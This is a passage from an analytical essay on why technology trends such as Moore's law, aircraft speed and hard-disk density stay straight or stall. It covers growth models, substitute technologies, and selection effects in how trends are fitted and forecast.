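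|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 33 | 14 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 1,100 | 80 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 8.2 | 36,000 | 290 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 16 | 1.2 million | 790 | 7.5 |

Constant effort still improves the technology 790-fold in forty years, and the curve has no ceiling, unlike an S-curve. But on a log plot the line bends from the start.

The equation also bears on Pavitra's objection that noise should accumulate in self-feeding growth. When β is above zero, a technology that falls behind its path still has easier ideas to find, so it grows faster until it catches up. With the values in the table, half of any shortfall disappears in ten years. If yearly shocks are as large as those for transistor costs, the typical gap levels off at just under one doubling instead of growing without limit. A correction this slow would be hard to detect in Farmer and Lafond's short cost series.

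### Why ideas might get harder to find

Suppose researchers try techniques at random from an unchanging pool, and only the best one matters. After 1,000 tries, they need another 1,000 for an even chance of beating their best result, because the best of all 2,000 is equally likely to be in either half. After a million tries, they need another million. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a general version. After K tries, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality. A steady flow of records therefore requires an exponentially growing number of tries.

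The distribution does determine how large the improvements are. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a technique is better than x is x^(−β). A new record then improves on the old one by the same percentage on average, however good the old one was. If the number of tries grows at rate g, the best technique improves at rate g/β, which is the steady growth rate in Jones's equation with λ = 1. The model fits the US data in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997), where research employment rose sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

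But a single search of this kind would not produce a straight line for chips. With the values in the table, a record would arrive about every 14 years and typically raise density 150-fold. The economy in Kortum's model grows smoothly because its researchers work on a huge number of products. Something similar could happen within a chip if its density were the product of fifty factors that engineers improve separately. They would then make three or four improvements a year, of about 10% each. Farmer and Lafond's data imply steps of about that size for the cost of a transistor.

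The Pareto distribution is a strong assumption, because it makes extremely good techniques fairly common. With a distribution that has fewer extreme values, such as the normal distribution, exponentially more tries would not give exponential progress. Jones avoids this assumption by treating ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so 10 ingredients give about 1,000 recipes and 20 give about a million. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of a million recipes is only about twice as good as the best of a thousand. The quality of the best recipe therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, and it grows exponentially if the number of ingredients researchers have tried does too.

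The flow of valuable new ideas stays constant in Kortum's model but has to grow in Jones's, because each idea is a smaller percentage improvement. Jones points to rising numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers. Kortum's patent series was flat partly because it left out foreign inventors, whose US patents had grown rapidly. In both models, though, research effort has to keep growing.

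### Income in the United States

orthonormal's puzzle began with US economic output, and Jones (2002) studied a closely related trend. Income per person had grown by about 1.8% a year for 125 years. The line was not perfectly straight, since growth was 2.2% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.7% after 1970, but it had no lasting bend.

Over the same period, education and research effort both rose a great deal. Less than 25% of American adults had finished high school in 1940, and more than 80% had by 1993. The share of workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%. Most theories of growth imply that such increases would have made incomes grow faster, at least for a while.

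Jones argues that growth would have been slower without increases in schooling and research. Each increase raised growth temporarily, and a long series of them kept growth above the rate that the economy could otherwise sustain. Jones calls this a constant growth path, as distinct from a balanced growth path, on which growth could stay the same for ever. In Jones's model, rising schooling and research intensity account for about 80% of US growth between 1950 and 1993. Growth in the world's population, which supplies more researchers even if their share of the workforce stays the same, accounts for less than 20%.

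Neither schooling nor the share of workers in research can rise forever. If both stopped rising and the rest of the model held, growth would gradually fall from about 2% a year to below 0.4%. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) expect growth to slow at some point, but think that new researchers in countries such as China and India could postpone this for a few decades. They add that growth could rise if AI replaces some workers.

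The US trend therefore resembles a succession of S-curves in one respect, because it stayed steady with the help of inputs that must eventually level off. But Jones takes the paths of schooling and research from the data, so the calculation does not explain why they rose at just the pace needed to keep growth constant.

### Why should effort and difficulty match?

Alexander wrote the Slate Star Codex essay after a conference about the study by Bloom and colleagues. Participants suggested that most researchers add little because the best were already in the field, that universities had become worse places to do research, or that people had made the easy discoveries first. Alexander preferred the last explanation. He compared phosphorus, which one man discovered in urine in the 17th century, with element 117, which required a rare material from the United States along with a nuclear reactor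 and a particle accelerator in Russia.

Alexander also argued that we should expect constant progress from exponentially growing effort by default. Around 1930 the long-run growth rate of the US economy was about 2% a year, and the country has roughly 25 times as many researchers today. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, it would now be 50% a year.

This is a good argument against growth rising in proportion to effort, but it doesn't explain why growth stays constant rather than drifting up or down. Alexander admits he has no explanation and jokingly credits the "Gods of Straight Lines". One idea in the essay is that progress resembles a thousand coin flips a year. Like other models of many small steps, this would explain why a trend is smooth but not why its average pace stays the same.

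Jones's equation provides part of an answer. If effort grows faster than difficulty, progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and the growth rate settles again. Effort and difficulty need not match at the start, but effort has to keep growing at a steady rate, and the equation does not explain why it would.

Kortum argues that harder discoveries are also worth more. In a growing economy, a better technique is used to make more goods, so a patent on it earns more. People take up research as long as it pays at least as well as other work. In the model's steady state, the value of a patent therefore rises as fast as the cost of making a patentable discovery, and a constant share of a growing population does research.

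For chips, a simpler explanation may be that firms spent whatever was needed to double transistor counts every two years, because they had to keep up with the roadmap and their rivals. Effort would then have grown exponentially because the target did, which would explain why effort closely matched difficulty. Such spending can continue only as long as sales cover it.

Other critics doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without accelerating, a problem that could have several causes besides diminishing returns. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead. That possibility is a bigger problem for the study's economy-wide results than for its chip results, because transistor density measures a technical achievement whether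 or not anyone buys the product.

Someone at the conference objected that the number of researchers cannot grow exponentially forever, so science should stagnate. Alexander replied that people who say an exponential trend can't continue have a poor record, and that AI might one day do the research. He also concedes that Moore's law seems to be slowing down. The good record of trend lines in general is weak evidence that a particular trend will continue when its main input is about to stop growing.

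### Paying for the next S-curve

Research effort can rise while new technologies replace old ones, and both probably happened with chips. Jones's equation relates progress to the amount of research, whichever technologies deliver it. The succession account describes those technologies but not what they cost. Sales of existing chips paid for the research behind fins, EUV machines and other substitutes while older methods were still improving.

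Spending more on a driver does little once it is close to its ceiling. For example, no research budget could have removed the limit on how sharply an ordinary transistor switches off, so chip makers had to spend on other improvements. If each new driver had cost the same as the last, research productivity would have fallen as a driver levelled off and recovered when the next one took over. The long decline that Bloom and colleagues found suggests that new drivers cost more than the ones they replaced.

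In the earlier example of a fourfold gain every four years, the values in the table imply that each driver needs about 30% more research than the one before. If the industry stopped increasing its effort, the next three drivers would take 4.6, 6.0 and 7.9 years instead of four years each. The trend would bend even with plenty of S-curves left to start. Something like this may be happening at TSMC, which is putting off High NA EUV until the machines are cheaper.

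## Why have some trends stalled although substitutes existed?

A more expensive driver can still take over if someone is willing to pay for it. The official airspeed record for jets has stood since 1976, although a rocket plane flew twice as fast in 1967. Hard disks nearly stopped getting denser around 2010, although engineers had filed a patent more than half a century earlier on the method that now makes them denser.

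### Airspeed records

Aircraft speed fits the succession account well up to the 1960s. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips near the speed of sound, and aircraft with piston engines have hardly sped up since 1939, when one reached 755 km/h. The fastest in 2017 reached 855 km/h. Jets took over after the war, and by 1965 the record had passed 3,300 km/h. Cockburn (1968), in *A New Phase in Aviation?*, put the doubling time of aircraft speeds at a decade for over 50 years. The official records give a similar average of 9.2 years from 1906 to 1965, but the pace varied a great deal.

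| Period | Record at start and end (km/h) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 41 to 204 | 3 |
| 1913–1939 | 204 to 755 | 14 |
| 1939–1953 | 755 to 1,215 | 21 |
| 1953–1965 | 1,215 to 3,332 | 8 |
| 1965–1976 | 3,332 to 3,530 | 135 |
| Since 1976 | 3,530 | no growth |

The third period was slow partly because secrecy during the war kept faster flights out of the record books. One family of Lockheed aircraft set the last two records. Its best-known member, the SR-71 spy plane, reached 3,530 km/h in July 1976.

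Faster engines already existed. The X-15, a rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004 with an experimental jet engine. Neither counts toward the record, which is for crewed jets that take off from the ground, because both were dropped from a bomber. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the limit of ramjets, which compress air by their own forward motion, at about 3,500 km/h. But the record did not stop at the limit of an engine. The SR-71's turbojets worked only partly as ramjets at top speed, and an uncrewed ramjet vehicle had passed four times the speed of sound in the 1950s.

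Heat was a more serious obstacle. Air that piles up against the front of an aircraft turns its kinetic energy into heat, and that energy grows with the square of the speed. The air reaches a little over 400°C at the SR-71's record speed and passes 1,600°C at twice that speed. A better engine doesn't reduce this heating, so the old technology and its possible successors shared a limit. The Aerospace Industries Association was already warning of a "thermal barrier" in its newsletter seven years after the first aircraft broke the sound barrier.

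The X-15 showed that a crewed aircraft could survive such heat for a few minutes. Building one that could do so routinely would have been expensive, and few people wanted it. Cockburn saw no imminent civil or military demand for hypersonic aircraft (those that fly faster than about five times the speed of sound) and thought the pursuit of speed no longer dominated the field. Missiles could deliver bombs faster than any bomber, and satellites could take photographs without risking a pilot.

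The trend could not have lasted much longer anyway. If the record had kept doubling every decade after 1976, it would have reached about 28,000 km/h by 2006, which is orbital speed, at which a vehicle does not need wings to stay up.

### The Air Force's speed curve

In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest vehicles over time, hoping to use the trend for planning. If the curve continued, machines would reach orbital speed within four years and could go to the Moon soon after. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and astronauts landed on the Moon twelve years later. Kevin Kelly tells this story in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, taking it from Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*.

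The story is weaker evidence for straight trend lines than it sounds. Aircraft speed had doubled about every 7.4 years since the Wright brothers, and orbital speed was 4.5 doublings above the 1953 record. A straight line on a log plot would therefore have reached orbital speed around 1987. To project it by 1957, the Air Force must have used a curve that either bent upwards or included rockets, such as the German V-2, which had passed 5,000 km/h during the war.

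Orbital flight was also easier to imagine in 1953 than Kelly suggests. In 1948 a technical committee advising the US military had judged a satellite clearly feasible, but found no military or scientific use that justified the cost. This substitute for aircraft had no buyer until the Cold War created demand for it. Vehicle speeds then kept rising with rockets, while aircraft speeds levelled off. Whether a substitute took over therefore depends partly on which vehicles the measure includes.

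### Passenger aircraft and Concorde

Airliners reached roughly 900 km/h around 1960 and still fly at about that speed. Many engineers had expected them to keep getting faster. Romberg, of the Boeing Airplane Company, thought supersonic airliners would probably carry most long-haul traffic. Cockburn was more cautious, but also expected demand for them to grow on the longer international routes.

Concorde, a faster substitute for subsonic airliners, carried about 100 passengers at a little over 2,100 km/h from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France flew it, with seven aircraft each. When they retired it, the top speed of passenger travel fell by more than half.

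One reason was that each doubling of speed benefits buyers less than the last. A flight from London to New York is about 5,600 km. Going from 465 to 930 km/h saves six hours, the next doubling saves three, and the one after that saves an hour and a half, while the trip to the airport takes as long as before. Steady percentage gains in speed therefore save passengers less and less time, while the extra fuel and engineering cost more.

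Airlines could get more for their money by carrying more people. In *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, Rosenberg and Thompson measured an airliner's productivity as its speed multiplied by its seats. This rose enough with each new aircraft to keep lowering the operating cost per passenger mile. According to NASA, a Boeing 747 could carry 374 to 490 passengers at about 930 km/h. It therefore produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as many seat-kilometres per hour as Concorde, at less than half the speed. Productivity, the more useful measure, kept growing after speed had stopped because airliners gained seats.

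Regulation cut Concorde's market further. People on the ground hear a supersonic aircraft's shock wave as a boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde could use its speed only over the sea. Later supersonic airliners would have faced the same ban unless their designers quieted the boom.

Government money might have paid for a successor. Congress had stopped funding a US supersonic airliner in 1971, but in 1978 a House committee asked for a new assessment of whether a second generation would justify more federal research. This led to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980). No second generation entered service. In June 2025 a US executive order directed regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, but by late 2026 no airline was flying supersonic passengers. Apart from Concorde's 27 years in service,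 airliner speeds have been flat for about 65 years.

### Telephone lines that suddenly got cheaper

The cost of long-distance communication fell slowly for decades, then faster. Larry Roberts, who designed the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, tracked the cost of sending a terabit of data. Kelly reports in The Technium that this cost halved every 79 months from before 1960 until about 1993, and every 12 months after that. At the later rate, it fell by the same proportion in five years as it had in the previous 33.

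The main substitute, optical fibre, had been carrying telephone calls since the 1970s. Roberts attributes the fall in costs that began in 1993 to fibre, to a method of sending many colours of light down one strand, and to deregulation, which let competitors push prices down. It's hard to separate these causes. Congress passed the deregulating law, the Telecommunications Act, in 1996, not in 1993 as Kelly says, so it cannot have started the fall. Competition had been growing since the break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984, and may have mattered more than the law.

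Still, the speed of the change suggests that physical limits had not set the old pace. A monopoly that earns money from its existing cables has little reason to make them obsolete, even when it owns the better technology.

### What does a substitute need?

These cases suggest three conditions for a trend to continue. One is that buyers must keep wanting improvement on the same measure, which they largely stopped doing with aircraft speed. Kelly gives the example of digital cameras, whose pixel counts grew exponentially for about a decade, until buyers had enough pixels and began to care about speed and low-light performance. Sensor makers could have kept adding pixels, but spending shifted to other measures.

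It also helps if several candidates are under development and if they don't share a limit. The second of these matters more than it might seem. Suppose each of n candidates has a chance p of being ready in time, independently of the others, and that there is also a chance q of an obstacle that blocks them all. The chance that at least one takes over is then

(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

If each candidate substitute has a 50% chance of working (p = 0.5) and they share no obstacle, the chance that at least one works is 50% with one candidate and 88% with three. If there is also a 40% chance that a shared obstacle blocks them all (q = 0.4), those chances drop to 30% and 53%, and no number of candidates can raise them above 60%. Extra engine designs did little for aircraft speed because heat and sonic booms affected all of them.

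Flash memory, which stores data in phones, meets all three conditions. Its makers could no longer rely on shrinking the memory cells, but they could stack them and store several bits in each. Density has grown by a steady 30% a year since about 2010, according to storage engineer David Rosenthal's post *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). That is about a 50-fold gain in 15 years. Rosenthal expects both methods to reach limits eventually.

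### Hard disks

Hard disks seemed to meet the conditions too. Mark Kryder, then chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, told Kelly that flash would probably hit a barrier well before disks did, but disks hit one first.

Disk density, the number of bits per square inch of disk, grew by an average of nearly 40% a year for most of 50 years, then by only about 10% a year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lasers vs. Microwaves*. The earlier growth was uneven. Kelly describes how IBM, which held the key patents, improved density by about 25% a year until around 1990. Competitors with smaller disks were improving faster, so IBM raised its target to 60%, and by the late 1990s the industry was increasing density by more than 100% a year.

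The slowdown had a physical cause. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and random heat can flip a grain. A standard estimate of how long a grain keeps its direction is

lifetime ≈ 10⁻⁹ seconds × e^(KV/kT)

K is how strongly the material resists flipping, V is the grain's volume, and kT is the energy of random heat at temperature T. If KV/kT is 60, the lifetime is over three billion years. Halving the grain's volume cuts the lifetime to three hours. Smaller grains therefore need a material with a higher K, but writing on such a material takes a stronger magnetic field than disk heads could supply.

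Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) gets around this by warming the spot with a laser, usually for less than a nanosecond. The material is easy to write on while warm and holds the bit firmly once it cools. Getting HAMR to work reliably in a product took decades. Engineers at RCA filed a patent on the principle in 1954, and Seagate started work on it in the late 1990s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*.

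The industry repeatedly expected HAMR drives earlier than they arrived. Rosenthal noted in DSHR's Blog (2015) that they should have shipped in 2009. In 2014 an industry consortium published a roadmap that predicted HAMR would arrive by 2017 and raise density growth to 30% a year, as CDRinfo reported. Computerworld reported that this would mean drives of 100 terabytes (TB) by 2025. Seagate's own plan, reported by The Register (2018), was less ambitious but also slipped.

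| Plan | Promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2009 | HAMR drives in 2009 | Selected customers got samples in 2022 |
| Consortium, 2014 | 10 terabits per square inch and 100 TB drives by 2025 | About 2.2 terabits and 44 TB in 2026 |
| Seagate, 2018 | 48 TB drives in 2023 or 2024 | 44 TB in 2026 |
| Seagate, about 2023 | 50 TB drives by 2026 | Now planned for 2028 |

The best hard drives now store an estimated 2.2 terabits per square inch. I scaled this up from an IEEE roadmap's figure of 2 terabits per square inch for a 40 TB drive, reported in Tom's Hardware's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap*. The best drives stored 0.86 terabits per square inch in 2014, so density has grown by about 8% a year since then. At 40% a year, it would have reached 49 terabits per square inch, about 22 times as much. Even the forecasts that looked pessimistic at the time were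 too high. By 2013, both big disk makers were predicting growth of about 20% a year, as Rosenthal reported in DSHR's Blog (2013).

### Why did three conditions not save the disk?

Disk makers had more than one possible substitute. Seagate chose heat, while Western Digital promised drives by 2019 that would use microwaves to help flip the grains. The consortium was also counting on a third method, which would give each bit its own tiny island of magnetic material. The disk industry also had a shared roadmap, much like the chip industry's.

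But the candidate methods shared some of the same obstacles. In a talk for Seagate, Trantham (2026) said that higher density requires, among other things, smaller grains, a narrower gap between head and disk, and smaller sensors to read the bits. Heating the disk solves the writing problem but not these three. Every method has to read smaller bits as density rises. A bit measures about 51 by 13 nanometres at 1 terabit per square inch and 21 by 10 at 3 terabits.

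Disk makers may also have been short of money. Laptop and phone makers were switching to flash, so disk makers had to fund a difficult new technology from a shrinking part of the market. Seagate's revenue was $14.9 billion in 2012 and still only $12.2 billion in the financial year that ended in mid-2026 (Mellor, 2026, *Seagate HAMRing customers*). Demand from data centres is strong now, and in the last quarter of that financial year Seagate shipped 34% more capacity than a year earlier, at record profit margins. It's less clear that demand was as strong when the trend broke.

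EUV lithography was also about 14 years late, but multiple patterning kept the lines on chips shrinking in the meantime. The biggest difference is that disk makers found no comparable way to keep raising density while they waited. They filled drives with helium, which let them fit in more disks, and Tom's Hardware reports that capacity doubled from 10 TB in 2016 to 20 TB in 2021 while density stayed near 1.1 terabits per square inch. An extra disk adds area rather than density, like the second die in an AI processor, and a drive has room for only a limited number of disks.

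This adds a fourth condition. A substitute that works in the laboratory must also be ready for the factory when improvement in the old technology slows, or something else must sustain the trend until it is ready. The first three conditions make this more likely but don't guarantee it.

HAMR has now restarted the growth in density after about 13 slow years. The best drives had about 1.2 terabits per square inch in 2023, so the estimate for 2026 implies growth of about 22% a year, which is a real recovery but still well short of 40%. Seagate began shipping its 44 TB drives to two cloud companies in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers* describes them as having ten disks of over 4 TB each. Seagate's laboratory has demonstrated 7 TB per disk, but the company's plans for over 80 TB in 2031, which Tom's Hardware also reports, imply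 growth of only about 13% a year from here. At these rates density will not catch up with its old trend line, because the gap widens every year that density grows by less than 40%.

Buyers have gained even less than the density figures suggest. On Seagate's October 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked why the cost per terabyte, which used to fall by 15%, was now falling by only about 5%. The finance chief blamed higher parts prices from suppliers and said Seagate was passing the increases on to customers. Most of Seagate's data-centre capacity was already committed until 2028.

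## How much of the straightness comes from choosing which trends to look at?

The growth of hard-disk density was once called Kryder's law, after the same Mark Kryder who expected flash to hit a barrier before disks did. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2005 version of the law, in which density grows a thousandfold every 10.5 years, or doubles about every 13 months. Over the previous fifty years, disks had averaged about half that pace. People began calling the trend a law soon after its fastest stretch, and it stalled about five years later.

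Selection effects can make technological progress look steadier than it is. People remember the trends that lasted, switch to a new measure when the trend in the old one bends, and choose where a graph starts and ends. They also treat a close fit to a straight line as remarkable, although almost anything that keeps rising will fit one on a log plot.

The years after a trend gets its name are a fairer test than the years before, because nobody could have used them to pick the trend. Kryder's law failed this test. Moore's law held up well for over forty years after the 1975 forecast, at least for transistor counts. But many people made forecasts in the 1970s, and the ones that went wrong are mostly forgotten.

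### A coin toss that looks like Moore's law

A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for. If every point is on the line, R² is 1. Mollick, for example, finds that steady growth accounts for 97% of the variation in processor speeds, and that the fit is much better without two chips sold for economy computers.

A high R² proves very little. A technology that either doubled or stood still each year, depending on a coin toss, would follow a random walk with drift. Anyone can repeat the simulation by using the decimal digits of π instead of a coin, with an odd digit meaning a doubling and an even digit meaning no progress.

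The first forty digits produce 22 doublings, with none in years 18 to 23 or 32 to 36. Even so, a straight line fitted to the logarithms has an R² of 0.98 and a doubling time of 2.0 years. The result could be mistaken for Moore's law, though nothing keeps it on the line and no new driver replaces an old one.

The same forty years also show how much the choice of dates matters.

| Years plotted | Doublings | Doubling time from first point to last (years) |
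|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 22 | 1.8 |
| 0 to 17 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 17 to 36 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 23 to 40 | 10 | 1.7 |

The same coin produced the whole series, but someone who stopped in year 17 could announce a law of doubling every 17 months, and someone who looked at the next 19 years might search for a physical limit that had slowed the growth.

For a random walk whose growth is large compared with its shocks, R² typically falls short of 1 by about

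1 − R² ≈ 0.8 × K² / (g²T)

Here g is the average yearly growth and K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, both on a log scale, and T is the number of years. For the coin, g and K are both half a doubling, so the shortfall is 0.8/40, or 0.02. A longer series gives a higher R², even though the walk strays further from its original path. With the growth and shocks that Farmer and Lafond estimated, a pure random walk would typically have an R² of about 0.995 for the cost of transistors and 0.95 for the cost of solar panels. So an R² of 0.99 is not evidence that planning, succession or anything else is keeping a trend straight.

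### What does Moore's law measure?

In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) joked that the law had come to mean "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that looks straight on a semi-log plot. He later wrote in a chapter of *Understanding Moore's Law* that people had connected it to nearly any exponential change in technology. If people apply the name only to trends that are straight, a trend that bends can't count as evidence against the law.

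Mollick describes Moore's law as several laws that replaced one another. The 1965 version counted all components, including resistors and capacitors. Semiconductor Digest points out that counting only transistors must therefore break the original line. One of the first integrated circuits on Moore's graph had four transistors and six resistors, so it counts as ten under the old rule and four under the new one.

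By the early 1980s people applied Moore's law mainly to memory chips. Processors would have fallen below the curve, and they disappeared from the graphs. They later returned, often measured by speed. Intel's 486 roughly doubled in speed, from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991, with the same number of transistors. The doubling time was flexible too. Moore had said only that it might approach two years, and Mollick argues that people adopted the actual pace of about 26 months as the law after the fact.

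Readers often did not know how Moore had chosen the chips. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the 1975 graph in two widely read magazine articles. Moore had labeled the graph as showing complex circuits, but Noyce left this out of his label, so a graph of chips picked for being close to the limit seemed to show chips in general.

Moore was open about such choices. In the 1995 paper, he redrew his 1975 forecast to show what he "should have said", with the slowdown starting immediately, and the later chips fitted the new line better. He also noted that lines had become finer at a nearly exponential rate "if one neglects the first point". He gave a good reason for neglecting it, because the first transistor of this type had not used the finest lines available. But people look harder for good reasons to exclude a point when it misses the line.

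Changing the measure differs from input substitution because it lets the line continue even though nothing has replaced the old driver. For example, whether the transistor trend held in 2024 depends on whether Nvidia's B200, which has two dies, counts as one chip. The choice of tasks in an AI test can affect its trend in a similar way. One safeguard is to keep plotting the old measure as well.

### Twenty-five technologies, one step at a time

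Studying many technologies together makes it harder to pick only the ones that fit. Sood and colleagues collected data on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. They used one measure per market, such as lumens per watt for lamps, and recorded the best product on sale each year. The data cover 804 technology-years (one technology in one year) and go back to 1879 for incandescent lamps.

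Sood and colleagues then compared nine forecasting methods, including a new one called Step And Wait (SAW). SAW assumes that performance stays flat for a while and then jumps, and it predicts the next wait and the next jump from the technology's own history and the histories of the other technologies. They held back the last five years of each technology's data, fitted the methods to the rest and measured the forecast errors. They ran most methods again with extra information, such as the year a technology was introduced and how many others it competed with.

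| Method | Assumed path | Median error | Median error with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAW | Steps and waits | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | Steps and waits | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | Steps and waits | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | Constant growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
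| Regression on yearly changes | No fixed shape | – | 0.55 |

The errors are on a log scale. If the logarithms are natural, like those used for the study's growth rates, SAW typically missed by about 22% and the exponential by 57%. Assuming no change did better than the exponential and all three S-curves.

This is good evidence against using a smooth curve to forecast the next few years, but it doesn't show that models with steps are better in general. Tobit II also assumes steps, and it did almost as badly as the exponential. With extra information, the exponential did slightly better than both of SAW's stepwise rivals. SAW had the smallest error, or tied for it, on only 10 of the 25 technologies. When Sood and colleagues measured errors as a percentage of performance instead, SAW tied with the exponential at 7%.

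The way Sood and colleagues collected their data also favours steps. The best product on sale often stays the best for years while engineers keep improving the technology in the laboratory, but they assume that nothing improves between recorded steps. They list this among the study's limitations. Another of their rules works against steps, because when two sources disagreed, they chose the figure that fitted better with the rest of the series.

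Very few of the technologies grew nearly as fast as Moore's law. Wireless data transfer grew by 0.60 a year in natural logarithms, faster than a doubling every 18 months, and optical fibre came close at 0.44. Incandescent lamps grew by only about 0.02. Disks and other magnetic storage doubled every 28 months over the whole period, less than half as fast as Kryder's law.

### How far can we trust a past slope?

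Farmer and Lafond's series were not a random sample either. They started with 66 cost series, chosen mainly because the data were available, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. These included crude oil, US corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals and metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends just before the 1973 oil crisis made raw materials more expensive. Costs fell by more than 15% a year for only five of the 53: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

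Farmer and Lafond forecast costs from past dates, estimating the slope from the previous five yearly changes. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. In a random walk with drift, the estimated slope is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. The values in between cancel out, so one unusual year at either end changes the slope of the whole forecast.

If the yearly shocks are independent, the typical error is

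K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where τ (tau) is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years used to estimate the slope. The first term under the root comes from future shocks and the second from getting the slope wrong. For a ten-year forecast, a wrong slope accounts for two-thirds of the squared error with five years of history, but only a quarter with thirty.

At the estimated slope, the cost of a transistor should halve about 7 times in ten years. The formula gives this forecast a typical error of 1.9 halvings with five years of past data and 1.3 with thirty. But across all technologies, squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent, because good and bad years come in runs. Correcting for this raises the two errors to about 2.6 and 1.7 halvings, or factors of roughly six and three in cost.

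Plotting costs against total production instead of time, an approach known as Wright's law, doesn't avoid these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Even so, the forecasts are some of the best evidence that selection isn't the whole explanation. Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond used more history, up to 16 years, and they shrank about as much as expected if each technology has a fairly stable slope. A longer history would not have made forecasts more accurate if the slopes came only from a lucky choice of dates. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, there were signs that progress was slower than predicted, although fewer technologies had enough data for that test.

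Farmer and Lafond still introduced one kind of selection when they used each complete series, including the years they later forecast, to decide which technologies were improving and leave out the rest. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to exclude, and would probably have been too optimistic about some of them.

### Looking for trends that jump

By contrast, the research group AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain a jump, because it wanted to know how often technology improves abruptly. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes about ninety suggestions, some from people who answered questions online or responded to a bounty, and others from image searches for abrupt graphs. The researchers had no formal procedure for choosing among them and could use only those with data.

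They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a 95-year jump.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) covers 38 trends, 20 of which had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve had a jump of at least a hundred years that clearly broke an established trend. Grace (2020), who wrote up the results, attributes these largest jumps to ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are, because it had searched for them.

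Several trends had no ten-year jump even though the researchers expected one. Particle accelerators were one example. Telecommunications, measured by capacity multiplied by distance, also had no such jump between 1840 and 2015, although the technology changed from telegraph wires to optical fibre. The succession account predicts this absence of jumps when drivers overlap.

Some of the jumps depend on which curve the researchers assumed. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for this.

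The study also provides little evidence about how many trends slow down. If a technology stalls for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, it is back on its old line, and AI Impacts does not count a jump. A technology that stalls and never recovers has no jump either. AI Impacts did find a fairly sharp change in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

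A less selective sample gave similar results. *A prior for technological discontinuities* took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. It judged that 19 had a jump, 12 of them big, and that another 13 might have had one. These judgements were based mostly on encyclopedia articles rather than data, so they are rougher than those of AI Impacts.

### Can progress be both smooth and jumpy?

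These results conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different lengths of time. For the typical technology in Sood and colleagues' study, SAW's estimates imply a wait of about 4.5 years followed by an improvement of roughly 70%. A five-year forecast therefore depends largely on whether one step arrives, and assuming no change does well. Over forty years there would be about nine steps. A regular staircase with n equal levels has an R² of

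1 − 1/n²

which is 0.99 for nine levels. A technology can stand still in most years and still look almost perfectly straight on a log plot.

The data also differ. Sood and colleagues followed the best product on sale, while many of Farmer and Lafond's cost figures are yearly averages. A cost series may also exist because someone found the progress worth recording.

### Are there more straight trends than chance would produce?

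A trend could be straight by coincidence only if unrelated speedups and slowdowns cancelled out decade after decade. Suppose a technology's doubling time in each decade is drawn at random between one and four years, uniformly on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the doubling times in five decades are all within a factor of 1.5 of each other is about 1 in 36, and the chance that they are all within a factor of 1.2 is about 1 in 750.

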